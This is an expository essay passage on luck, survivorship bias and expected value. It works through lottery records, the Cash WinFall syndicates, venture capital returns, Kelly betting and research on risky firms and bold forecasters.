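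Every ticket in a lottery has the same chance of winning a given prize, but founders differ in their chances of success. Suppose one founder in ten has a 10% chance because of talent, money or contacts, and the rest have a 1% chance. Among 1,000 founders, the 100 with better odds produce 10 successes and the other 900 produce 9. If one of these successful founders tries again with the same odds, her chance averages 5.7%, compared with 1.9% for a newcomer. Her success is a good reason to invest in her next company, but a much weaker reason to copy how she makes decisions, because an imitator does not acquire her talent or contacts.

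Hard work doesn't improve a lottery ticket's odds, but it improves the prospects of most businesses. If a founder succeeded because of her effort, the lottery analogy is wrong about her. Her success isn't evidence for her intuition either, and somebody who copies only her habit of following hunches will miss what mattered. The expected value of starting a business should also include the owner's time, because a losing ticket costs a few dollars, while a failed restaurant can take several years as well as money.

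A lottery player also learns nothing from a losing ticket about how to choose the next one, whereas a chef who puts a new dish on the menu finds out within days whether customers order it. If quick results like these can train a person's intuition, an experienced chef's hunch about a dish deserves more credit than a lottery player's hunch about a number. The chef may have no such training in choosing a city to move to, because people do that only a few times in their lives.

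Finally, people can often stop or change course. A café owner who rents a market stall for a month before signing a five-year lease loses less if the idea fails, so even a hunch that will probably fail may be worth testing. But being free to stop does not help if the bet itself never improves. A manager who plays the die bet until he rolls a six always finishes on a win, but he needs six rolls on average, paying $3,000 and receiving $1,000. His average loss is $2,000, six times the average loss on a single roll.

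This is an instance of Wald's equation, named after the same Abraham Wald who studied the damaged aircraft:

expected total result = expected number of bets × expected value of one bet

No rule about when to quit can make a losing bet profitable if every bet has the same expected value, the expected number of bets is finite, and the player decides whether to continue by looking only at earlier results. A café owner who spends a month selling at a market before signing a lease is in a better position, because she learns something about how the lease would turn out.

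### The man with 252 prizes

Researchers can calculate how many lottery wins are too many for luck to explain, and *Some People Have All the Luck* (Arratia, Garibaldi and colleagues, 2015) does this for the Florida Lottery. Lawrence Mower, a reporter at The Palm Beach Post, obtained the records of every prize of $600 or more from 1993 to 2013, just over a million of them. Ten people had each claimed more than 80 prizes. When Mower asked the head of the lottery about them, she said that they could be lucky. He took the list to three mathematicians, and the four of them wrote the paper together.

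One kind of $1 ticket in Florida's Play 4 game has a 6 in 10,000 chance of paying $800, so it loses 52 cents on average. Suppose an honest but reckless gambler sells a house for $175,000 and spends the money on these tickets, using any winnings to buy more, until nothing is left. By Wald's equation, the gambler should expect to buy about 337,000 tickets and win about 202 times. That would make them one of the most frequent winners in the lottery's history, even though they lost all the money from the house. A long record of wins therefore proves neither cheating nor a profitable method.

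One of the ten, Louis Johnson, had claimed 252 prizes, including 57 of $5,000 each from Play 4 tickets that had a 1 in 10,000 chance of winning. Winning 57 times takes 570,000 tickets on average, which would cost $570,000 and return $285,000 in prizes. Johnson might have been luckier than average and bought fewer. But if he had bought 175,000 tickets, he would have expected 17 or 18 wins, and the probability of 57 or more would be about 1 in 16 trillion.

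That is the probability for Johnson in particular, but Mower noticed him only because he had won so often. As with the songwriters, the relevant question is how likely it is that anybody would have such a record. Arratia and colleagues compare this to asking how amazing Joe DiMaggio's 56-game hitting streak was. They supposed that all 19 million residents of Florida had bought 175,000 tickets each. The chance that at least one of them would win 57 times is at most 19 million times the chance for one person, which comes to 0.0000012, or just over one in a million. Few people could spend anything like $175,000 on one game, so luck is not a believable explanation even under assumptions very generous to Johnson.

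For each gambler, the researchers then calculated an amount of money such that, even if every Floridian spent that much, the chance of anyone winning as often would be less than one in a million. For Johnson, counting many of his other prizes, the amount was at least $2 million.

The most frequent winner was less suspicious than Johnson. A man from Hollywood, Florida, known as H in the study, had claimed 570 prizes, all but one of them in Play 4. A player can bet multiple dollars on the same Play 4 number, and the lottery records a winning $100 bet as 100 prizes. The Palm Beach Post paid the lottery to retrieve a sample of H's tickets, which suggested that he had won only six bets between 2011 and 2013, the largest for $212. He had collected $2.84 million, or perhaps $1.85 million after tax. If he spent all of the $1.85 million on Play 4, his chance of doing so well was about 1 in 625. Any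 one gambler is unlikely to be that lucky, but when many people gamble heavily, someone is likely to be.

H's 570 recorded prizes were compatible with luck, while 252 were not, because H's came from a few large bets. H's prizes therefore count for little more than those few wins, just as 100 songs that chart because of one fashion count as a single attempt.

Arratia and colleagues concluded that two of the ten gamblers could just have been lucky, and that the other eight were either cheating or spending implausible sums on tickets. Mower's articles appeared in March 2014, and the state began raiding shops within days. *Math leads to law enforcement activity* (2014), a web note by one of the study's mathematicians, reports that Johnson confessed to cashing in tickets for other people. This is a crime in Florida, partly because it lets winners avoid having unpaid taxes or child support deducted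 from their prizes. Dishonest clerks also told customers that winning tickets were worthless and then claimed the prizes themselves. OPPAGA's *Lottery Transfers Continue to Increase* (2015), a review by the Florida legislature's research office, counted 35 retailers whose contracts the lottery had ended by October 2014. *Some People Have All the Luck . . . Or Do They?* (Arratia, Garibaldi and colleagues, 2015) reports that 52 stores had lost the right to sell tickets by the following summer.

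According to the study's summary, investigators confirmed illegal behavior by the gamblers the study had identified. The details are less complete: they include confessions from some of the eight suspects but don't cover each of them. The calculation could not have shown what any of them did, because it tests only whether honest luck at a plausible cost can explain their record.

One couple on the list, who ran stores around Gainesville, had cashed in 226 large prizes worth more than $560,000. According to Mower (2014), in *Lottery suspends sales at 11 more stores after Post investigation*, they attributed their wins to a loophole that they said let them profit every year. Experts and lottery officials rejected the claim, and the lottery suspended sales at their store on suspicion of fraud.

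WUFT's *How we investigated the Florida Lottery* (2026) describes how student reporters at the University of Florida reviewed 1.5 million scratch-off claims from 2015 to 2025 and found about 70 players with more than 100 wins each. One had won 358 times, mostly at a shop that his uncles own. In WUFT's *Close connections, big wins* (2026), Skip Garibaldi, one of the mathematicians from the earlier study, estimates that an honest player would have had to spend at least $15 million to win that often. Nobody has accused that player of wrongdoing. A statistician interviewed by WUFT (2026) lists innocent explanations, such as buying in bulk, choosing games with many large prizes left, or finding winning tickets that other people had thrown away, but still considers so many large wins very unlikely.

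The Florida researchers could rule out luck because they knew the exact odds of each ticket and could put an upper limit on the number of players. Someone judging a founder with three successful companies doesn't know the odds of each success or how many people tried. Even after the researchers ruled out luck, skill was not the most likely explanation, just as Hubert Pearce's scores did not establish that he had ESP.

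### A lottery worth playing

The Gainesville couple's loophole convinced no one, but Cash WinFall, a lottery game Massachusetts introduced in 2004, did have a real one. Players paid $2 to choose six numbers from 46. If the jackpot reached $2 million and nobody won it, the lottery divided the money among the smaller prizes, making them five to ten times as large as usual. These "roll-downs" happened about every three months.

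The Tech's *Inspector General's Report on 'MIT Group'* (2012) describes how James Harvey, in his last semester at MIT, compared lottery games for a project in January 2005. Within a few days he worked out that a roll-down ticket was worth more than it cost. In the next roll-down, on February 7, a ticket that matched four of the six numbers paid $2,364, and the chance of matching four was about 1 in 800. That prize alone was therefore worth about $2.95 per ticket on average, almost a dollar more than the ticket's price.

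About 50 people put in $20 each, and the group bought 500 tickets. One ticket matched four numbers and, together with some smaller prizes, turned their $1,000 into about $3,000. Without that ticket they would have got back only about $640, and a batch of 500 has no four-number match slightly more than half the time. Without a four-number match, the trial would probably have lost money, but the method would have been just as good. Harvey played because of his calculation, and the $3,000 added little to it.

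The more tickets a group buys, the less luck matters. A group that buys 300,000 tickets should get about 375 four-number matches, and the actual number will rarely be far from that. Harvey's group grew until it could buy this many for each roll-down, which made a profit almost certain as long as nobody hit the jackpot. The state's Inspector General estimated that the group made at least $3.5 million before tax on bets of $17 million to $18 million over seven years. The Tech's *Lottery officials knew about Cash WinFall's flaws* (2012) reports that all the betting syndicates together spent about $40 million and won an estimated $48 million.

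Some of the group's $3.5 million profit is better described as wages. The lottery did not accept betting slips printed by computer, so members filled in the ovals by hand, and they had to find shops willing to spend hours processing their tickets. Harvey worked on it almost full time for seven years, and two or three others gave it a lot of their time. If four people had split the whole profit equally, each would have made about $125,000 a year before tax.

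Whether any one of Harvey's tickets won was luck, but the tickets had a positive expected value, so a lucky win can still come from a good bet. Somebody who bought a ticket on a hunch during a roll-down also made a bet that was profitable on average. That didn't make the hunch a good way to choose, because it could just as easily have come in an ordinary week, when a ticket lost money on average, whereas Harvey had a method for picking the profitable weeks.

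On a list like Mower's, Harvey's group would have looked as suspicious as Johnson. In August 2010 it bought enough tickets to trigger a roll-down by itself and cashed in 860 of the 983 winning tickets worth $600 or more. But Harvey could explain how he won, and he kept boxes holding millions of losing tickets to show auditors. The Massachusetts Office of the State Treasurer's *Comment on Report by Office of the Inspector General* states that the inquiry found no evidence of illicit activity or collusion, although shops had bent or broken rules to sell so many tickets, with the agreement of some lottery officials.

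Other people got the same result by the same method. Ying Zhang, a biomedical researcher in Boston, analyzed the game with fellow scientists, made steady profits from the start and left his job in 2006 to concentrate on it. A third group, from Michigan, bought tickets on a similar scale. The manager in the magazine has no such support for his method, because about 500 of the 599 other people who used it on the same die lost.

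## Expected value when success is rare

A Cash WinFall player could look up the odds and the prizes, but someone who reads about a founder who followed a hunch and made millions usually learns only how much the founder made. To judge the hunch as a bet, the reader would also need to know how likely it was to succeed, how much the founder would have lost if it failed, and how much the founder could have earned by using the same years and money differently.

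### Two bets with the same failure rate

Suppose a method gives everyone who tries it a 1% chance of gaining $500,000 and a 99% chance of losing $10,000. In thousands of dollars, its expected value is

0.01 × 500 − 0.99 × 10 = −4.9

so entrants lose $4,900 on average. If the prize is $2,500,000 instead, the expected value is

0.01 × 2,500 − 0.99 × 10 = +15.1

and they gain $15,100 on average. Either way, 99 out of 100 entrants fail. Somebody who warns that most people who try this fail is right about both methods, but only the method with the smaller prize is a bad bet on average. There are 99 losers for every winner, so the prize has to be more than 99 times the loss, or $990,000, for the method to make money.

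Even a reader who knows the prize and the loss may not be able to tell a good bet from a bad one, because small chances are hard to estimate. With the $2,500,000 prize, the method breaks even if about 0.4% of entrants succeed. On average, entrants gain $2,550 if 0.5% succeed and lose $2,470 if 0.3% succeed. Among 1,000 entrants, those rates mean about five successes or about three, and luck alone often produces a gap that small.

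The calculation also assumes that entrants would otherwise have earned nothing. If each attempt takes a year in which the entrant could have saved $20,000 from a salary, the average gain of $15,100 becomes a loss of $4,900, the same loss as with the smaller prize.

### Investors who expect most of their bets to fail

As with Harvey's tickets, luck matters less to someone who can make the same kind of bet many times. The table shows the chance of ending up ahead after repeating one of these bets, if the outcomes are independent.

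| Number of bets | Chance of a profit, $500,000 prize | Chance of a profit, $2,500,000 prize |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 100 | 26% | 63% |
| 500 | 3% | 96% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 99% |

A single bet has a 1% chance of making a profit with either prize. Over 1,000 bets, a person almost always makes money with the larger prize and loses money with the smaller one.

Venture capitalists buy shares in many young companies in the hope of a few very large returns. Similarly, some grant-makers fund many research projects that will probably fail, because one great success could justify them all. Stanford (2025), in *AI, Megadeals, and the Making of a Concentrated Venture Market*, a note for the data company PitchBook, reports that about 80% of venture investments return no more than the money put in, while fewer than 5% return 20 times the money or more. If exactly 5% of a fund's investments returned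 20 times the money, and all were the same size, those investments alone would pay back the whole fund. Levine (2014), in *Venture Outcomes are Even More Skewed Than You Think*, cites older data from the investment firm Correlation Ventures, in which 65% of more than 21,000 financings returned less than investors had put in.

*How much does performance differ between people?* (Daniel and Todd, 2021) reports that the top 0.5% of companies funded by Y Combinator, a programme for new start-ups, held more than two-thirds of the combined value of all the companies it funded. In jobs such as cooking or delivering mail, the top 1% of workers produce 3% to 3.7% of the total output. A typical mail carrier's output is therefore close to the average for the job, but neither a typical start-up nor a famous one shows what the average start-up is worth.

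Returns also vary widely among the funds that hold these companies. Crowdfund Insider's *Venture Capital Fund Performance Analysis Reveals Industry Remains Top-Heavy* (2026) reports that at the end of 2025, a fund started in 2019 had to be worth 1.9 times the money paid into it to rank in the top quarter, and 3.01 times to rank in the top tenth, counting shares it had not yet sold. Stanford calculated that if SpaceX went public at its rumored value of $1.5 trillion, it would produce nearly as much value for its owners as all the sales and listings of American venture-backed companies in the previous five years. SpaceX has since gone public, and Fortune's *The SpaceX IPO marks a lopsided win for venture* (2026) presents the listing as an example of how uneven the industry has become.

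Investors may succeed without being good at choosing between companies. In *Do Venture Capitalists Beat Random Allocation?* (2026), Knicker, Bouchaud and Benzaquen studied 26,522 start-ups and 8,249 investors. They rebuilt each investor's portfolio 1,000 times, replacing every company with one picked at random from the same year, industry and region. The real portfolios were no more likely than the random ones to do extremely well, and the most successful investors did no better than luck would predict for the top of such a large group. About 18% of portfolios contained no company that raised more money within three years.

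Knicker and colleagues measured a company's growth by dividing its next funding round by its current one, which is only a rough guide to profit. They also note that public records of funding rounds tend to miss failures. Every company in the comparison had already attracted investors, so the result isn't evidence that giving money to founders at random would work as well.

Venture investing also differs from the table because companies often succeed or fail together. Sakamoto, Koyluoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Venture Capital Portfolio Outliers*, imagine a fund with 40 companies, each with a 4% chance of becoming a "unicorn", a private company worth at least $1 billion. The fund should expect 1.6 unicorns. If the companies' fortunes are independent, it has about a 20% chance of getting none. If they are all in one industry and share its good and bad years, the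 expected number is still 1.6, but the chance of getting none rises to 32%. Spreading the companies over five industries lowers that chance only to 29%. The researchers lacked good data on how closely start-ups' fortunes are linked, so they borrowed a figure from research on bank loans and used the prices of listed shares to estimate the links between industries.

A fund's losses are also limited, because an investor who buys shares for $1 million can lose at most $1 million. A failed grant usually loses only the grant money, although a project that can do serious harm needs a different calculation. As long as no single loss is large enough to stop the fund from making its other bets, the fund can tolerate most of its bets failing.

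### One person with one career

Each of the 40 founders in such a fund has a 96% chance of not building a unicorn. The fund can offset one founder's failure with another's success, but the founders can't unless they agree beforehand to share what they earn.

In *The Burden of the Nondiversifiable Risk of Entrepreneurship*, Hall and Woodward (2010) studied what American founders with venture funding earned over about 20 years. They estimated the average payoff at $4.4 million in an early version of the study and $5.8 million in the published version. Almost three-quarters of the founders received nothing when they and their investors cashed out, while a few received more than a billion dollars. The *median* founder, the one in the middle when all the founders are ranked by payoff, therefore received nothing.

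A founder deciding whether to start a company also has to consider how much the money would improve their life. Going from $20,000 to $1 million changes most people's lives much more than going from $20 million to $21 million. Economists describe this with a *utility function*, which assigns a value to each level of wealth based on its usefulness to a person. With a logarithmic function, for example, every doubling of wealth is equally valuable. Someone with this function should take the bet with a 1% chance of winning $2,500,000 and a 99% chance of losing $10,000 only if they already have more than about $615,000. Someone with $50,000 should refuse it, even though its expected value is $15,100.

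Hall and Woodward made a similar calculation for founders. They assumed that founders are somewhat more cautious than the logarithm implies, and would only just accept a coin toss between doubling their wealth and losing roughly a third of it. In the early version of their paper, such a founder with less than $0.7 million of their own would be better off in a salaried job, even though the average payoff was $4.4 million. They concluded that start-ups attract people who are richer, less cautious, fonder of running a business or more optimistic than others.

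### Ten all-in bets

The gap between the average and the typical result becomes extreme when a person keeps staking everything they have. Suppose a coin comes up heads 60% of the time, and a bet on heads doubles the stake if it wins and loses it otherwise. Unlike the managers' die bet, this is a good bet, because each dollar staked becomes $1.20 on average.

Suppose 1,000 players start with $100 each and bet everything they have on each of ten coin tosses. The coin lands heads 60% of the time, and each bet doubles a player's money on heads and loses it all on tails. The players' expected average wealth after ten tosses is 1.2^10 = 6.19 times what they started with, or $619. But a player keeps anything only if every toss comes up heads, and the chance of that is 0.6^10, or 0.6%. About six of the 1,000 players will end up with 1,024 times their original stake, or $102,400 each, and the rest,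 including the median player, will have nothing.

Players who stake a smaller part of their money in each round do worse on average and much better in most cases.

| Share of wealth staked each time | Average final wealth (start = 1) | Median final wealth | Chance of ending ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 20% | 1.48 | 1.22 | 63% |
| 50% | 2.59 | 0.71 | 38% |
| Everything | 6.19 | 0 | 0.6% |

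If a magazine interviews one of the six survivors, she may advise readers to bet everything whenever the odds are good. Unlike playing the lottery, this strategy makes money on average, and its average is the highest of the four. It is still terrible advice for nearly everyone who follows it. If the 1,000 players agreed in advance to pool their winnings, though, each could expect about $619, much as a fund pools results for its investors.

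Writers on LessWrong have argued about whether expected value is the right measure for such a game. *Kelly betting vs expectation maximization* (2023) calls it a terrible statistic for an all-in player, because the player's wealth will almost never be close to it. An earlier post, *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility*, defends expected value on the grounds that staking everything each time gives the highest average final wealth, however many rounds there are. If that seems reckless, the post argues, the reason is that the millionth dollar is worth less than the first, which is also a reason to be cautious in a single round.

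The defence is right that repetition doesn't create the problem, but most people value money less as they get more of it, so they still have good reason not to play this way. Choosing whatever gives the best median would also be unwise, because it ignores how bad the worst 49% of outcomes are.

A popular compromise is the Kelly criterion, named after the researcher John Kelly, which for this coin means staking 20% of one's money each time. Anyone with a logarithmic utility function would choose the same share. Kelly used the logarithm because logarithms add up when wealth is multiplied repeatedly. In a passage quoted in *The Kelly Criterion*, he wrote that his use of it "has nothing to do with the value function" that a gambler attaches to money.

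When people play this game for real money, many bet too much. Haghani and Dewey (2016), in *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, gave 61 people $25 each and half an hour to bet on a coin that they knew would come up heads 60% of the time. The players could keep what they won, up to $250. Despite the favorable odds, 28% lost everything, and only 21% reached the maximum. The losers may have bet too much for reasons other than trying to get the highest average.

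Because winnings above the $250 limit are worthless, cautious betting is the best way to get a high average. According to one comment on *Kelly betting vs expectation maximization*, in a version with 300 tosses the best possible play averages $246.61, and staking 20% each time, up to the limit, averages $238.04. Aiming for enormous gains makes sense only if they are available and the person would get enough use out of them.

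### Founders who refuse to sell

A founder who turns down an offer to buy the company is making something like an all-in bet. In the debate under *Explicit and tacit rationality*, the pseudonymous writer gwern questioned whether this is usually wise, even for those it makes billionaires. Mark Zuckerberg turned down hundreds of millions of dollars for Facebook when social networks often collapsed and Facebook had already ruined some of its rivals. Other founders rejected generous offers and ended up with nothing, and few people remember them.

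Suppose a founder with $1 million in savings can sell the company for $500 million or keep going and end up making either $5 billion or nothing. A founder who cares only about the average outcome should keep going if the chance of success is above 10%, while one with a logarithmic utility function should sell unless the chance is above about 73%. So if a founder keeps going with a 30% chance and succeeds, the success doesn't show whether the decision was sensible, because that depends on what the founder wanted the money for.

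A reader replied that continuing to work at something you like may be a better choice than retiring young. This is an exception, since a founder who enjoys running the company gets that enjoyment as well as a chance of more money by keeping it. A founder who plans to give the money away also has more reason to aim for the highest average payoff, because a large charity can usually do nearly as much good with the second $100 million as with the first.

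In 2013, a forum member owned more than 500 bitcoins, worth about $120,000, and had no more than about $10,000 in other savings. To keep hindsight out of the argument, gwern asked, before the outcome was known, whether it was rational to hold the coins or sell them. One reader expected people to call the owner rational whatever happened, unless he held the coins and the price collapsed. Bitcoin has since traded at hundreds of times its 2013 price, so it is hard to consider the question now without hindsight.

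Other readers objected that he could have sold only some of the coins. One proposed a simplified version in which he has $10,000 and 500 coins worth $100 each, and a year later a coin is equally likely to be worth $10, $100 or $1,000. The average future price is $370, so to get the highest average he should keep every coin and spend his savings on more. With a logarithmic utility function, he should sell 200 coins. Founders often can't sell only part of their company, because a buyer may want all of it or nothing.

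### When nobody hears about the failures

So far the chances of success have been given. In practice, people have to estimate their chances from other people's results, and they hear about successes more often than failures. *Moonshots, investment booms, and selection bias in the transmission of cultural traits* (Hirshleifer and Plotkin, 2021) presents a mathematical model of how this can lead companies to keep investing in projects that lose money on average.

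In the model, companies decide one after another whether to invest in the same kind of project. Nobody knows whether that kind makes money on average (a good project) or loses it (a bad one). Each company uses the earlier results it can see to update the odds with Bayes' rule, and invests if it expects a profit. If all the results are visible, companies are certain to abandon a bad project eventually. They may also abandon a good one after an unlucky start, because once a company decides not to invest, there are no new results to change anyone's mind.

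Hirshleifer and Plotkin then suppose that successes are more likely to be seen than failures, and that companies don't allow for this. For example, a good project might succeed 60% of the time and a bad one 40%. Success earns $1.20 for every dollar at risk and failure loses the dollar, so a good project gains 32 cents per dollar on average and a bad one loses 12 cents. If companies hear about every success but only half the failures, then out of every 100 bad projects they hear about 40 successes and 30 failures. The success rate they see is 57%, much closer to a good project's 60% than to the true 40%.

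With these chances, the boom is bound to end if a success is at most 60 ÷ 40 = 1.5 times as likely to be seen as a failure, because companies will eventually see enough failures to abandon the bad project. Above 1.5, visible successes outnumber visible failures in the long run, and the boom may never end. Here successes are twice as visible. If companies initially think good and bad projects are equally likely, they stop investing once they have seen three more failures than successes. The chance that this ever happens is (60 ÷ 80)^3, or 42%, so there is a 58% chance that companies go on investing in a losing project forever.

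The model leaves out some things that would end a real boom. Hirshleifer and Plotkin note that if the companies compete, each new one reduces the profits of those that follow, and the falling results eventually put others off. A company could also infer from hearing nothing about so many earlier projects that most of them probably failed, but companies in the model never do this.

Hirshleifer and Plotkin use "moonshot" to mean a project that is unlikely to be the good kind but would pay very well if it were. They expect the bias to be strongest for moonshots, because a surprising and enormous success attracts more attention than a modest one. They also expect it to be stronger among small start-ups than large companies. If Ford's biggest project fails, newspapers report it, but hardly anyone notices when a small start-up closes. In their example, 999 of 1,000 start-ups fail and one becomes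 as large as Google.

Hirshleifer and Plotkin did not test the model on data about real companies, and it fits start-ups only loosely because it requires good projects to succeed more than half the time. Still, it shows that companies can reason carefully about the results they see and be badly wrong because they don't see the rest.

The same bias can have benefits. In the example, companies would abandon a good project 30% of the time if they saw every result, but only 4% of the time if they missed half the failures. New ideas often help people other than the company that paid for them, so a country may gain from projects that lose money for the companies themselves.

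## Why risk-takers are over-represented among the most successful

The companies in Hirshleifer and Plotkin's model could either invest in one kind of project or stay out. People planning their lives have more options, some much riskier than others, which affects who ends up at the top.

In a hypothetical group of 10,000 people, 9,000 are careful and 1,000 are bold. Each careful person has a 0.1% chance of ending up with 1,000 and otherwise gets 50. Each bold person has a 2% chance of ending up with 1,000 and otherwise gets nothing.

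| | People | End with 1,000 | End with 50 | End with nothing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 9,000 | 9 | 8,991 | 0 | 51 |
| Bold | 1,000 | 20 | 0 | 980 | 20 |

The bold make up a tenth of the population but about 20 of the 29 people at the top. A magazine that interviewed all 29 could truthfully report that most of them had taken a big risk, and that a bold person was 20 times as likely as a cautious one to get there. But a cautious reader who copied the typical winner would lower their average result from 51 to 20.

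Whether risk-takers are the majority at the top depends on their share of the population. With 100 bold people and 9,900 careful ones, the top group would contain about two bold people and ten careful ones. The bold would be over-represented, making up 1% of the population and 17% of the winners, but most interviews with winners would still be with careful people.

Risk-takers are also over-represented at the top if their results differ from those of careful people only in how widely they vary. The usual measure of this spread is the standard deviation. In a bell curve, about two-thirds of results lie within one standard deviation of the average. Suppose both groups' results follow bell curves with the same average, but the risk-takers' standard deviation is twice as large. A risk-taker then has a 6.7% chance of finishing at least three of the careful group's standard deviations above the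 average, compared with 0.13% for a careful person. If taking risks also lowers the average result by one of those standard deviations, the risk-taker's chance of reaching the same level is 2.3%, still 17 times the careful person's. Even with that lower average, a risk-taker is almost 5,000 times as likely to finish at least five of those standard deviations above the careful group's average.

*A normative theory of luck* (Liu and Tsay, 2023) describes a 1991 model by the organizational theorist James March in which many firms compete, each with its own average performance and variability. As the number of competitors grows, the firm that comes first is increasingly likely to be the one with the most variable results, whatever its average. A weak firm therefore has a reason to gamble if only first place counts.

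### Risky firms among the survivors

A researcher could find the 980 bold people who ended up with nothing, but failed companies close and their records often disappear. Jerker Denrell, who studies organizations, worked out how these missing records distort the evidence about management.

Denrell got the idea at a seminar about people who had founded several companies, according to Krakovsky (2004). She was writing for Stanford's business school, where Denrell then taught. The speaker said these founders were unusually persistent and could win support for projects most people doubted. Denrell thought people would need the same qualities "in order to fail spectacularly". A founder who gives up early or persuades nobody to invest cannot lose very much.

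Denrell published a formal version of the argument in 2003, and *Chance Explanations in the Management Sciences* (Denrell, Fang and Liu, 2015) restates it. In the model, each firm's performance P varies around an average, and only firms that perform above some threshold c survive. The average performance of the survivors, E[P | P > c], rises with the variability of P, even if the average over all firms stays the same. This is because more variability produces more very good and very bad results, and the threshold removes only the bad ones.

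For example, suppose 1,000 firms follow a cautious practice and 1,000 follow a risky one. Both groups have an average return of 5%, but the standard deviation is 5 percentage points for the cautious firms and 20 for the risky ones. Every firm that loses money closes. About 841 of the cautious firms survive, with an average return of 6.4%, and about 599 of the risky firms survive, with an average return of 17.9%. A consultant who studied only the survivors would find that the risky firms earned 11.5 points more, although the two groups had the same average return before any firms closed. Even if the risky practice cut its users' average return to zero, about 500 of them would survive, with an average return of 16%.

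A practice can be risky without looking like gambling. Popular business books advise companies to focus on a single core business, and they can cite many successful companies that did so. But a company that puts all its money into one product will usually have more variable results than one that spreads it around, and Denrell points to Kodak and Xerox as focused companies that performed badly. Acting on a hunch without collecting information also makes results more variable, so judging it by surviving firms will make it look better than it is.

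Denrell told Krakovsky that outcome bias leads people to call the same behavior visionary if it worked and reckless if it did not, even when they know as much about the failed company as about the successful one. He also asked some experts on "best practices" whether they had studied failures, and they said no, because they were interested in success.

The 2003 result shows that a harmless or harmful risk can look beneficial, but not how much of the observed link between risk and success comes from this effect. That depends on how many firms failed and how badly.

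### Calling the next big thing

Forecasters are easier to study than companies because a newspaper that publishes their forecasts keeps a record of the wrong ones too. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), Denrell and Christina Fang, a management professor at New York University, argue that correctly predicting an extreme event, such as a huge hit, can be a sign of poor judgement. They derived this from a formal model of forecasting, then compared it with the results of two laboratory experiments and with economists' forecasts in the Wall Street Journal.

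A simple model with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Demand for new products varies around an average with a standard deviation of 1. Before a launch, each forecaster forms an impression of demand, which equals the true demand plus an error. The error also has a standard deviation of 1, so half the variance in impressions is error. Someone who uses all the available data knows how much demand usually varies and how unreliable impressions are, so they halve the impression's distance from the average. If their impression is 2 above average, they forecast 1 above average, while someone who trusts their gut forecasts 2.

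Call a product a hit if its demand is more than 2 above average, which happens 2.3% of the time.

| | Uses all the data | Trusts the impression |
|---|---|---|
| Share of products they forecast to be hits | 0.2% | 7.9% |
| Share of actual hits they had forecast | 6% | 64% |
| Share of their forecast hits that become hits | 61% | 18% |
| Average size of error | 0.56 | 0.80 |

Both forecasters have the same information, but the one who trusts the impression is ten times as likely to have predicted any given hit. Even if only a tenth of forecasters trust their impressions, they will make up 53% of those who predicted it. Those who trust their impressions also have larger errors on average, and fewer than one in five of the hits they predict happen. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* gives the same explanation of Denrell and Fang's result. Extreme outcomes are very rare, so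 managers who consider everything they know seldom predict them, while those who rely on gut instinct often do. Fang warns that the "forecaster of the year" awards may go to "a procession of cranks".

The economist Steven Levitt gave an extreme example on the Freakonomics podcast. His mother, who says she is psychic, predicted a stock market crash every year and was right twice in 15 years. She would have predicted a crash whether or not one was coming, so her two successes are no evidence that she can foresee crashes.

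Failing to predict a hit does not necessarily show poor judgement either. In the Harvard Business Review interview *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, Denrell (2013) says that the people who expected Elvis and the Beatles to fail were probably being sensible, given what anyone could know at the time.

According to the summary printed with the interview, the people in the laboratory experiments who made wild bets that succeeded were on average the worst predictors, though others remembered them for their successes. Denrell thinks that personality led them to make such bets. He says that people outside the laboratory also have incentives to be bold, such as television ratings.

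### Three years of economists' forecasts

Every six months, the Wall Street Journal asked about 50 leading economists to forecast figures such as inflation and unemployment. Denrell and Fang analyzed the interest rate and inflation forecasts from seven consecutive surveys. They counted a forecast or an outcome as extreme if it was more than 20% above or below the average forecast. For each economist, they calculated the share of extreme outcomes for which he or she had made an extreme forecast. Economists with a higher share tended to have a larger average error. The correlation was 0.53, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

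The economists who correctly predicted more of the surprises tended to be less accurate overall. The one with the most correct extreme forecasts, six, was the least accurate, missing by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others.

Denrell's example of a hunch is Sung Won Sohn, whose forecast came closest in the last survey period. He predicted high inflation when most forecasters expected it to be low. According to the Journal, he credited an intuition he had after visiting a California jeans company that could not keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. He reasoned that people who would pay so much for jeans must have money to spend. In the two previous periods, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55. Since Denrell picked Sohn for his success in the last period, the two earlier ranks are a fairer measure of his ability, but two results are too few to show whether he was a poor forecaster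 or an unlucky one.

A writer on Daily Speculations, a blog about financial markets, asked why Denrell and Fang had used data only from mid-2002 to mid-2005 instead of a longer or more recent period, and whether they had chosen the starting date to suit their thesis. The writer also thought that the correlation of 0.53 was close to automatic, because people who often stray far from the average forecast are bound to have larger errors.

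The writer offers no evidence that Denrell and Fang chose the dates to get the result, but the period is short. The roughly 50 economists all faced the same few surprises, so their results are not independent and tell us less than a sample of that size normally would. The model also predicts poor accuracy for bold forecasters only if extreme outcomes are as rare as careful forecasters believe. In years with frequent large shocks, such as a financial crisis, the bold forecasters might have been more accurate. The laboratory experiments, which the writer dismisses as contrived, support the same conclusion and do not depend on the state of the economy in those years.

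The correlation between correct extreme forecasts and larger overall errors is not automatic. Correctly predicting an unusual outcome should lower a forecaster's overall error, because that forecast is closer to the truth than the average one. The people with the most correct extreme forecasts can only have larger errors overall if they miss badly at other times. A forecaster with better information could have predicted the surprises and been accurate the rest of the time as well. The complaint that the correlation is automatic is still partly right, because the correlation does not show why these economists were so bold.

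The economists may have made bold forecasts on purpose. CXO Advisory's *Why Gurus Go to Extremes* summarizes a 2007 paper in which Kenneth Lichtendahl and Robert Winkler modeled forecasters whose reward depends on beating one another. In their model, it is rational for forecasters to state extreme probabilities and accept worse accuracy, as a weak firm in March's model might gamble to come first. The Journal reported which economist came closest, so one who wanted to be first had a reason to differ from the rest, although Denrell says he and Fang chose the Journal's survey because the economists had no incentive to be optimistic. A bold forecaster will be less accurate whether the cause is bad judgement or a wish for attention, so the lesson for someone choosing an adviser is the same.

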